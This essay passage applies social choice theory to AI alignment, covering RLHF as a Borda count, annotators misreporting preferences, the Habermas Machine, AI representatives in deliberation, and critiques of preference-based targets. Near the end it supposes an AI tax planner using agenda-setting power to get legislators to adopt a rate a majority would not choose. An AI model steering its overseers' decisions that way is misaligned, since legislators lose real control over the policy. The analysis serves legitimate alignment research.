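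Neither theorem applies when there are only two options. Majority voting then meets all of Arrow's conditions, and nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is also the only method for two options that treats voters equally, treats the options equally, and breaks a tie in favour of an option that gains a vote. The players in the 2022 study compared two rules, so neither theorem is a problem for their individual votes. Both become relevant when researchers use such votes to find the best of many rules.

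When people vote honestly between two options at a time, the outcome can depend entirely on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the order can choose the result. If the three players first choose between A and B, and the winner then faces C, B wins the first vote and C wins the second. If they start with B and C instead, C wins the first vote and A wins the second.

Voters may also vote against their true preferences. In the first of these sequences, C wins and player 2 gets nothing. If she instead votes for A over B in the first round, although she prefers B, A wins that round and then beats C, and she gets 4 coins. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies here because the whole procedure has three possible winners, even though each vote offers only two options.

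### How the voting rule changes the winner

The method of counting votes can change the result even when there is no cycle. Suppose three voters rank three policies in the order A, B, C, and two voters rank them in the order B, C, A. A majority of three to two prefers A to each of the others.

Suppose three voters rank A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third. The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 point for each second place. A receives 6 points, B receives 7 and C receives 2, so B wins. Without C, A would win by three votes to two. C changes the winner even though all five voters rank it below B.

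Both results are defensible, since a majority supports A and nobody ranks B last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Borda count tends to favour widely acceptable compromises. Critics reply that this can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. The votes can't settle which kind of popularity to aim for, so the designer has to decide.

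### RLHF as a Borda count

Many developers of language models have made this choice without stating it. In standard RLHF, they pool people's comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. They usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which the kidney study also used. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that, under certain conditions, these scores rank the options in the same order as a Borda count.

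The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can give each option any score. In the best fit, each option's average predicted win rate equals its average real win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the options in the same order as their real average win rates.

Among the five voters above, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. The table shows the result of fitting Bradley–Terry scores to their preferences.

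| Comparison | Real voters | Predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The averages match, but the model predicts that most people would choose B over A, when most choose A. More data would not correct this, because one score per option cannot represent these preferences. Fitting the lopsided contest makes the model less accurate on the close one.

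Later training can magnify the error. RLHF makes a language model more likely to give high-scoring answers, and developers choose the strength of this adjustment. If A and B start out equally likely, a mild adjustment might make the model choose B over A 58% of the time. An adjustment ten times as strong would raise this to about 95%.

The scores also depend on how often each option appears in the comparisons. If A and B are equally common, A scores higher when C makes up less than a fifth of the options people see, and B scores higher when C makes up more. If researchers trained a planner on pooled comparisons of many tax rules, including a lot of unpopular rules could lead it to choose a rule that beats those easily over one that wins every close contest. HCRM's training avoided this problem because it used a single rival, but the result then depended on which rival was used.

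A small step in preparing the data, even one meant only to remove noise, can change the voting rule again. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers collect several opinions on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the winner changes to A.

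Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from pooled comparisons can always rank options by their average value to people, even with unlimited data. Such a method can do so in some cases, such as when individual differences are like random noise that affects every option in the same way. That assumption seems unlikely to hold for redistribution, because a rule that pays the tail players more usually pays the head player less.

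### When the reward model is too simple

Real reward models don't meet the conditions of the Borda result. They are trained on limited data, and they score every option with the same network, so changing one score also changes others. Sharing a network lets them score options nobody has compared, but it can lead to worse errors than a Borda count would make.

For example, suppose a model scores tax rates by multiplying the rate by a single number, and everyone prefers 30% to 40%, 40% to 20%, and 20% to 10%. The model can only learn that higher is better or that lower is better. Because people prefer the higher rate in most comparisons, it learns that higher is better and ranks 40% above 30%, even though everyone prefers 30%.

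A more flexible model would avoid this particular mistake. However, Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues that, for a broad class of training methods, a model that adds up weighted features can reverse a preference that everyone shares. Others have since extended the result to richer models. The proofs don't show how often this happens in practice. Designers could at least check whether their model respects the comparisons on which everyone agreed.

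### People who know their answers train the planner

Voters can also gain by lying in a Borda count. Suppose two of the three voters who prefer A falsely rank B last. A still has 6 points, but B falls to 5 and C rises to 4, so A wins. In RLHF, the same two people could claim to prefer C whenever they compared it with B. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that people who compare answers have an incentive to misreport what they want.

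Players in the 2022 study had nothing to gain from lying, but they might if they expected to live under the rule that their data helped to train. Tacchetti and colleagues raise this danger but cite no experiment that tests it. They also suggest that the problem has no direct parallel in language models, which seems mistaken, because Siththaranjan and colleagues had already shown that annotators in RLHF can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

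Under the libertarian rule, a head player who contributes nothing in order to mislead the planner loses 6 coins a round, or 60 over ten rounds. If this led the planner to pay head players one more coin a round, it would take them 60 rounds under the new rule to recover the loss. Holding back isn't worth it in a half-hour game, but it could be for a tax that lasts for decades.

One person among thousands would hardly change the trained model. The main danger is groups that can coordinate, such as an industry association whose members all threaten to stop investing. Researchers could make coordination harder by choosing participants at random and not telling them who the others are. They could also collect data from people who will not live under the rule, but those people might behave differently because they have less at stake.

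In another approach, from auction design, researchers train a network to run an auction and penalise it for "regret", the most that any bidder could gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reports that the computer can underestimate regret because its search may miss the most profitable lie. An auction can then seem safe in training and still be open to manipulation. The penalty also covers only lies told to a finished mechanism, not misleading behaviour while researchers are still collecting the training data.

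### Lotteries and other repairs

If there is no single winner, a designer can choose between the options at random. A maximal lottery sets the chances so that, on average, no other option or lottery would win a majority against it. It gives each of the three divisions of 12 coins a chance of one third, so every player gets 4 coins on average. When one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it.

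| Method | Five voters, policies A, B and C | Three players, divisions A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count, or RLHF under the conditions above | B | Three-way tie |
| Copeland rule | A | Three-way tie |
| Maximal lottery | A | Each with a chance of one third |

The same idea appeared in the 2022 tournament. Koster and colleagues describe the liberal egalitarian rule as the tournament's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that if both designers chose it, neither could win more votes by switching to another rule. A maximal lottery is a Nash equilibrium of the same kind of contest, except that designers may also choose at random. Randomness was unnecessary in the tournament because one rule beat the rest.

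Nash learning from human feedback applies this to language models. Developers train the model to produce answers that people would prefer to those of any competing model, instead of giving each answer a score. In practice, the competing models are usually versions of the model itself.

A language model can easily give different answers on different occasions. For a tax system, taking turns would sometimes work better than a lottery. If the three players used A, B and C for one year each, every player would receive 12 coins over the three years.

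A lottery doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to lie. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, random dictatorship is the only kind of method that is always safe from lies and never picks an option that everyone thinks is worse than another. The 2022 study used this kind of lottery to settle its votes. A maximal lottery is a different method, so people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

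### How much welfare can comparisons lose?

A designer who wants to maximise average welfare may accept some loss if it has a known limit. Halpern and colleagues report results by Gölz and colleagues, who assume that each person assigns every option a value between 0 and 1 and compares only one pair of options. A number *η* describes how consistently people choose the option they value more. If *η* is 20, someone who values one option 0.1 more than another picks it 88% of the time.

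When *η* is large, no method that uses only these comparisons can guarantee more than about 2/*η* of the best possible average welfare, which is about a tenth when *η* = 20. Maximal lotteries reach this limit. The option that RLHF scores highest can provide as little as about 1/*η*, or a twentieth when *η* = 20, and possibly much less. These approximations become more accurate as *η* grows.

The guarantee gets worse when people choose more consistently, because their votes then show less about how strongly they feel. If people who hardly care often pick the option they like less, the share of votes reflects the strength of people's preferences as well as which side they are on. But votes can't distinguish a slight preference from a desperate one if everyone always picks their favourite.

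The worst case of one tenth assumes the most harmful set of preferences that could have produced the same votes. Real preferences may be nothing like that, so real systems may lose less than nine tenths of welfare. Still, the proof shows that a better algorithm can only partly make up for the missing information.

Asking people for more information may therefore help more than changing the algorithm. If people split evenly over two options, they might all be indifferent, or half might strongly prefer each one. One comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, if preferences follow a fairly simple model, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out how preferences vary across the population, which makes it possible to pursue any welfare formula. Collecting a second vote is practical, since players voted twice in some of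 the 2022 study's pilot sessions.

Another approach is to record disagreement instead of averaging it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores, using data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. When the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range, this fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness dropped only from 68% to 66%. A planner could use such ranges to identify rules that divide people, although the researchers did not test this on policies.

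Adding a near-copy of a policy can also change which policy wins. Suppose policy C in the five-voter example is the same as B, except that it costs everyone £1 more. Adding C makes B the Borda winner. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues describe, reduce the problem by giving less weight to options that closely resemble others. Their proof assumes that people split almost evenly between two nearly identical options, but here all five voters prefer B to C because of the extra £1. Even if B and C each count as half an option, B's average share of support in pairwise comparisons is 57.5%, compared with 55% for A (counting an option's comparison with itself as a tie). Someone also has to define how similar two policies are, which could become a political dispute.

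### Problems with a stable answer

A search for a popular policy can still succeed. Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem both apply to methods that must handle any combination of rankings, and many practical questions don't produce every combination.

Suppose five people must agree on a tax rate. Their favourite rates are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and each person likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite. The middle choice, 30%, then wins a majority vote against any other rate. The three people who want at least 30% prefer it to any lower rate, and the three who want at most 30% prefer it to any higher one. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the middle favourite wins whenever the options lie on a line and each person's support falls away on both sides of their favourite.

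Choosing the middle rate also gives people no reason to lie. The person who wants 50% could claim to want 90%, but the middle rate would still be 30%. If she claimed to want less than 30%, the middle rate would fall further from the 50% she wants.

Among the rules in the 2022 family that pay players for their own contributions, one number sets how far those contributions are counted as fractions of the endowment. In the simulated tournament, a compromise halfway between the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules won 52.5% of the votes against the libertarian rule, and the liberal egalitarian rule won 50.6% against the compromise. Three rules are too few to prove a pattern, but the results fit the idea that most players wanted to move in the same direction, with less to gain at each step.

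That guarantee doesn't hold for rules that differ in two ways at once. The lack of cycles in the full tournament was therefore a finding about those simulated players, and researchers would need to check again with other people or a larger family of rules.

An and Du argue more broadly for learning from data. Classical theorems describe the worst case rather than the preferences people actually have, so they can lead designers to reject methods that would work well in practice. But An and Du also warn that learned methods can fail badly when the population changes or people start to behave strategically. A designer who relies on the absence of cycles in past votes should keep checking for them after the policy is in use.

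Narrowing the question to one dimension makes a stable answer more likely, but someone has to choose the dimension.

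## Can people shape a policy by discussion or through AI representatives?

People who vote between two rules can't change the question, suggest a third rule or persuade each other. Tacchetti and colleagues accept this criticism of training on votes, and hope that language models will help people reach agreement through discussion. Researchers have tried language models as mediators, which look for a position that a group can accept, and as representatives, which join the discussion in a person's place.

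### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested on people in the UK. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. A group of about five people takes up a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and goes through the following steps:

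1. Each person spends five minutes writing down their opinion in private.
2. A language model writes 16 possible group statements based on these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the 16 statements, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 to produce several winners.
4. People rank these winners, and each person writes a private critique of the one that comes top.
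5. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements. People rank these too, then choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

A round takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other directly.

The second model is a reward model. Unlike the one in standard RLHF, it makes a separate prediction for each person from what that person wrote, so it can represent disagreement within the group. The voting rule, the Schulze method, picks the statement that beats every other head-to-head, if there is one. It also prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote.

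HCRM and the Habermas Machine both rely on simulated votes. Players could only accept or reject HCRM as a whole, but people using the Habermas Machine can object to a particular sentence and see a new version minutes later.

### Comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the AI's. Participants preferred the AI's statement in 56% of comparisons.

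The human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system is better than an experienced mediator. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105 for the mediators' statements, and length affected people's ratings. People still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view.

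The critiques improved the statements. Participants in three further groups preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might simply have favoured a text they had put more work into, so the researchers asked another 245 people to write critiques and then rank statements that either used or ignored those critiques. These participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

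Discussion also brought people closer together. Agreement here means the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. It rose by about 8 points on average, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. However, views also converged in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, so private mediation may matter more than whether a human or an AI does it.

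### What happens to minority views

To check whether the system ignored minorities, the researchers used a language tool to place each text on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in each group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, this rose to 0.36.

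If the minority's average position is −1 and the majority's is +1, a minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.42, and a weight of 0.36 after revision moves it to 0.28. The revised statement still leans towards the majority, but less than the sizes of the two groups would suggest. The measure is rough, since a text's place on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own positions.

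On average, people's own views moved toward the majority. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority side in 20% to 26%. So minorities gained influence over the statement's wording but lost some supporters. This may reflect good persuasion, or some people may have given in once the statement acknowledged their objection.

A group statement doesn't decide a policy by itself. A minority that opposes a tax may endorse a statement that describes its objections fairly, and then lose the vote on the tax. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement they don't fully agree with because they consider the process fair.

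### A citizens' assembly without experts

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, income and region. The participants discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found no sign that a slant in the statements had caused these shifts.

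Citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts before they discuss an issue, but this one didn't. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes a way to assess how democratic an AI system is, points out that the Habermas Machine assumes its participants are already informed. If all five people in a group wrongly believe that a tax will raise no money, the system may help them agree on a well-written statement based on that mistake.

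Other critics question whether agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus, so a system trained to maximise endorsement may conflict with the theory it is named after. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic discussion. Private mediation protects people from group pressure but gives them little chance to build trust.

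The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a further concern in a letter to the journal *Science*, arguing that participants may trust the system because they think it is objective, without understanding that people chose how it ranks statements and how to train it (MINT Research, *Letter in Science (2025)*). By contrast, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion facilitated by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, any agreement the discussion produces will be among people who trust the technology.

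No independent team appears to have replicated the Habermas Machine's results, and the experiments covered only small groups in one country.

### From five people to a thousand

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) consider how the system might serve larger groups. They worry that a statement meant to please a thousand people would be short and bland, and that people couldn't easily check whether it reflected what they had written. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all 1,000 residents. People could inspect the statements at every level.

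Working in layers can distort the result, though. Suppose nine people sit at three tables of three, and each table passes on only its majority view. Four supporters of a plan can defeat five opponents if two supporters sit at one table and two at another. Statements that record disagreement would reduce this danger, but only if the system keeps the minority's view each time it combines statements.

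The second model also needs to predict everyone's rankings equally well. The 2026 paper warns that language models may be less accurate for people who don't normally write in standard English. Their preferences would then be represented less accurately than other people's. The paper suggests showing people their predicted rankings and letting them make corrections, which would help catch such errors.

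### Public principles for a language model

Statements from the public can also become instructions for training an AI system. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. Participants contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

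The researchers kept statements that had support across different groups of voters, removed duplicates and reworded the rest as principles. They then used Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. The model also picks which of two answers fits the principles better, and these choices replace some of the human comparisons in RLHF.

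*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared the model trained on the public's principles with one trained in the same way on principles written by Anthropic. The public's model showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. Roughly half of the ideas in the public's principles also appeared in Anthropic's.

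These tests show that using the public's principles did little or no harm to the model's abilities, but not that the 1,000 participants would have preferred the resulting model. The method also favours principles that few people oppose. Participants disagreed about whether AI should put the common good above individual liberty, so neither side's statement became a principle. A redistribution policy can't leave out such disagreements, because it has to settle them.

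### What public input has changed

Also in 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. The programme gave the public no power over OpenAI's products. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the programme and interviewed some of the teams. They found that the projects shared several rarely stated assumptions, and they encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

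A later exercise had a more direct effect. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, then compared their answers with the Model Spec, its own document on the subject. OpenAI changed some passages that people disagreed with, but it decided which disagreements should lead to a change, so the public's role was advisory.

Public consultation has sometimes changed an important policy without any help from AI. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper describes how patients, doctors and others objected to how the United States allocated kidneys for transplant. After many rounds of consultation, officials adopted a new algorithm that weighs ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. The process took 20 years. A language model could speed up the reading and drafting, but some of that time probably went into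 persuading people and institutions to accept a compromise, which may be harder to automate.

### A statement for each sizeable group

When people disagree deeply, a single statement may hide the disagreement. Generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead produces a set of statements that together represent the different views in a group. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that if *n* people take part and the set has room for *k* statements, each statement should represent *n*/*k* people.

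For example, suppose 100 people write about their city's transport and the set has room for five statements, so each must represent 20 people. A language model writes possible statements and predicts how each person would rate them. For each statement, the procedure finds the 20 people who like it most and notes the lowest rating among them. It chooses the statement with the highest such rating, counts those 20 people as represented, and repeats this with the remaining 80.

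If 60 people mainly want better buses, 20 want cycle lanes and 20 want cheaper parking, the cyclists and the drivers can each expect one of the five statements. The bus supporters can expect the other three, which might cover fares, routes and night services. A single statement meant to satisfy all 100 people might say only that the city needs better transport.

If 20 people all rate the same statement at least 4 out of 5, the procedure guarantees that at least one of them gets a statement they rate 4 or higher. Before it treated any of the 20 as represented, all of them were still available, so it could have chosen their shared statement and achieved a lowest rating of at least 4. It would have chosen another statement only if the lowest rating among the people that statement represented was at least as high. The first of the 20 to be represented must therefore have received a statement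 they rate 4 or higher.

The guarantee depends on the language model finding the best statements and predicting people's ratings correctly. It also doesn't protect groups that are too small. If only 15 people want better wheelchair access, they might not get a statement of their own, however strongly they feel. A city council that receives five statements still has to decide how to spend its money.

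### Sending an AI representative

Mediators save time for whoever runs a discussion, but participants still have to read, write and respond. An AI representative could do this for them. Because it speaks for a particular person, that person can complain if it gets something wrong.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI representatives with 746 Americans. The task was to divide a budget between four priorities on a topic in AI safety. For privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each person tried three processes in random order:

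- In direct discussion, the person debated with four AI agents that played invented people.
- With an AI representative, an agent interviewed the person and then debated the other four agents on their behalf.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the person, read four invented interviews and wrote the budget without any debate.

On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, the AI representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure depends on how satisfaction is measured, as the table shows. The table's first two columns of numbers are in standard deviations, and the last column is calculated from them, except for the two percentages that the researchers report.

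| Measure | Representative's lead over single AI | Direct discussion's lead over single AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | about 40% |
| Direct comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | about 58% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness questionnaire after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

People saw a representative as a reasonable substitute, particularly for fairness, but generally preferred to take part themselves. They also changed their own budgets slightly more after direct discussion, by 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9 when they were represented. Someone who sends a representative hears fewer of the arguments first-hand and has less chance to change their mind.

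Participants never discussed the budget with other people. When asked whether they would prefer a representative or a discussion with other humans, they were evenly divided. The budgets also had no real consequences, and people might be less willing to send an AI agent in their place when their own taxes are at stake.

### Representatives with unequal influence

Votes count equally, but some AI representatives can argue more effectively than others. Anthis and colleagues studied this in 5,947 simulated discussions, in which invented people gave their agents different instructions. The researchers measured each person's influence by how closely the group's budget matched what that person wanted. For instance, if someone wants to divide the money 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four priorities, and the group gives each 25%, the differences add up to 40 points. The match is 100 minus half of that,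 or 80.

Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state exact numbers. Stating the true numbers worked better than exaggerating them. Agents that spoke later also did better. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the other four models, and those based on Mistral Large had less.

These differences could bring back inequalities that a secret ballot removes, because people who know how to instruct an agent, or can pay for a better one, would have more influence. In the human experiment, participants with less cooperative agents also liked being represented more, relative to direct discussion, than other participants did. If everyone responds by making their agent more stubborn, nobody gains an advantage and the discussion gets worse. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried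 about this kind of manipulation.

Some remedies are simple. Everyone could use the same model, and the organisers could limit message length and randomise the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns to use when it likes. The effect of cooperativeness would be harder to remove, because a person who cares deeply about an issue may have good reason to want a firm representative.

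Agents can also be too agreeable. In an earlier test, the agents wrote a policy in ordinary language instead of dividing a budget. They agreed at the earliest opportunity in all 1,000 discussions, and the invented people they represented were easily satisfied. The researchers introduced the budget so that the agents could not settle their differences with vague wording, since giving more money to one priority means giving less to another.

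### What happens when people stop checking

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public website where AI agents represent their users in discussions, even while the users are away. Each agent interviews its user, stores what it learns in a written profile, and regularly looks for discussions to join. In a discussion, it writes an opinion for the user, can propose a group statement, and ranks the statements other agents have proposed. The site then uses the Schulze method, a voting rule, to pick the winning statement from these rankings. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

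The opinions that agents wrote on their own were too alike. Opinions in the same discussion had an average similarity of 0.745 (1 means identical) when agents wrote them from stored profiles, and 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Longer profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's usual view of a topic was replacing the user's. The size of the effect of interviewing is uncertain because the comparison included only 33 opinions from interviews on the topic, and users who agree to an interview may have more unusual views.

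Users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email showed them the action most likely to misrepresent them. But of 91 users with opinions on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting the profile changed only future opinions, so the agent's earlier mistakes still counted in past discussions.

The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges. They report that the most representative statements tended to be vague, while those specific enough to act on were less representative. But the judges' ratings conflicted on whether specific statements were less representative. Both judges gave the highest marks for specific content to a method that told a language model to be specific. One judge rated its statements more representative than those from a basic prompt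 only 26% of the time, and the other did so 87% of the time. No users were involved in this comparison, so nobody knows which judge was closer to their views.

An AI representative that its user never checks is little more than a simulated citizen with a real person's name attached. It may do more harm than a simulated citizen, because a report that 10,000 people took part will carry political weight even if most of them never read what their representatives wrote. Requiring each user to approve an opinion before it counts would prevent this, but users would lose much of the time that representatives save them.

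### Who has the authority to adopt a policy?

Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and would have elected officials decide which policies to adopt, so voters could remove the people who make the final decision. But whoever writes the proposals can have a lot of power even without a vote.

Suppose the five people from the earlier tax example, with favourite rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, are legislators. If they could propose any rate, 30% would win. But if the current rate is 10%, and they may only accept or reject the rate that an AI planner proposes, the planner can get a much higher rate adopted. If it proposes 45%, the three legislators who favour 30%, 40% and 50% will accept, because 10% is further from what they want. The legislature has then freely adopted 45% by majority vote, even though a majority would have preferred 30%.

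The political scientists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of power in 1978. It is greatest when the existing policy is bad. If the current rate were 25%, the highest rate the planner could get accepted would be just under 35%. An AI planner trained on a formula that rewards high revenue will propose the highest rate that can pass, even if it has no ambitions of its own.

The same problem can arise in a discussion. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that the Habermas Machine had no special method for making its 16 candidate statements diverse beyond avoiding exact repeats. If none of the 16 includes an option, people can raise it only in their critiques. Habermolt lets each agent add statements, which could give users more control, but most users leave the writing to their agents.

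*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a few people currently make most of the important choices in developing AI, and that the public should have a say at every stage, starting with whether to use AI for a task at all. It adds that people should decide democratically whose preferences count and how much, for example through a council that takes advice from experts. Someone would then have to choose the council, but every democracy has faced this problem, since each began with rules that nobody had yet voted for. Citizens can still improve those rules over time, and whether people can change the arrangements later matters more than who chooses them at the start.

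Tacchetti and colleagues write that policies gain legitimacy when they are transparent and people can understand how they work. Transparency also affects whether a legislature can amend a proposal or only accept or reject it. If legislators found the simple rule in the 2025 pool study too harsh, they could change the exponent in its formula from 22 to 10. Anyone could work out that the rule would then share 35% of a 180-unit pool equally, instead of 10%. To amend HCRM, they would have to ask its designers to retrain the network, and then find out what else had changed.

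## How much of the alignment problem does this solve?

A legislature that adopts an AI-designed rule relies on the system having aimed at the right goal and reached it. That depends on whose preferences the designers counted, whether preferences were the right target, whether the trained system pursues that target, and whether this will hold in new situations and for more capable systems. Votes are a workable training target when a decision is small and well defined, but training on them doesn't settle whose votes to count. The best experiments have also used systems too simple to pursue any other goal, so they don't show whether more capable systems would pursue the intended one.

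### Whose preferences count

Someone has to decide who votes before a planner can learn from the votes. Gabriel points out that every method of learning values from data involves a choice like this. Designers must decide, for example, whether to learn from everyone's behaviour or leave out people who behave in plainly unethical ways. He adds that studying what people choose can't show what they ought to choose, because people can be mistaken.

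Suppose a country lets only men vote, and a planner learns those men's preferences perfectly. The argument for giving women the vote still has to come from outside those preferences.

### Six possible targets

Designers must also decide what to learn from the people they have chosen. Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could follow. The table applies them to an invented town that asks an AI planner for a tax rule to narrow the gap between rich and poor.

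| Target | What the planner would look for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Any rule that narrows the gap, even by making everyone poorer | It takes the request too literally |
| Intentions | A rule that narrows the gap in the way the town meant | The town may be misinformed or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | The rule that residents' choices show they prefer | People sometimes choose things that harm themselves or others |
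| Informed preferences | The rule residents would choose if they knew the facts and reasoned well | Well-informed people can still want to harm others |
| Interests | The rule that is best for residents' health, security, education and so on | People's interests conflict, and something can be in my interest without my being entitled to it |
| Values | The rule that best fits moral principles the town accepts | Someone must choose the principles |

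The 2022 study used revealed preferences, since players voted with money at stake. They had also played ten rounds under each rule, which made their choices somewhat better informed.

Gabriel objects to revealed preferences partly because people have preferences about how others live. Some voters may support a tax because it hurts a group they dislike, and a planner that counts their votes like any others will act on their prejudice. Players in the 2022 game had little opportunity to vote this way because they were strangers who mainly saw each other's coins, but voters on a real tax would have plenty.

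Gabriel prefers values as the target, partly because a principle can combine several of the other targets. The town could, for instance, choose any tax as long as nobody falls below a minimum income. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) replies that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It defines them as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are only a means to something else. For example, a tail player might vote for a rule because it rewards effort. Rewarding effort is one of her values if she would still care about it when it no longer earned her more coins; otherwise, it was only a means to money. Researchers can ask people about this, though some will give the more flattering answer.

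### The case against preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. The usual approach, which it calls "preferentist", assumes that preferences adequately represent values, that rational people try to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should do the same on people's behalf. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes the preferentist approach as the dominant technical one.

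They first argue that a preference contains very little information. It ranks one option above another but leaves out the reason, so it is a poor guide to what someone would want in a new situation.

Some options may also have no ranking. In one of their examples, a person must choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference between them, yet not consider them equally good. If they were equal, an extra £10 in one country should decide her choice, but it probably wouldn't. A model that gives each option a single score has to treat one as better or both as equal, so it can't represent her view.

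Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, requires only that a person's preferences be consistent. Someone who consistently wants to humiliate others can meet this requirement. A planner could therefore satisfy rational preferences and still do wrong.

Combining preferences can also confuse different questions. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. This doesn't establish that the model should generate them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

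Another proposal is to align each AI system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate. An assistant would follow the standards of a good assistant, and a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. By the same logic, a tax planner would follow the standards of a good tax authority, such as treating similar people alike and explaining its decisions. A planner trained only on votes could break those standards and still win the vote.

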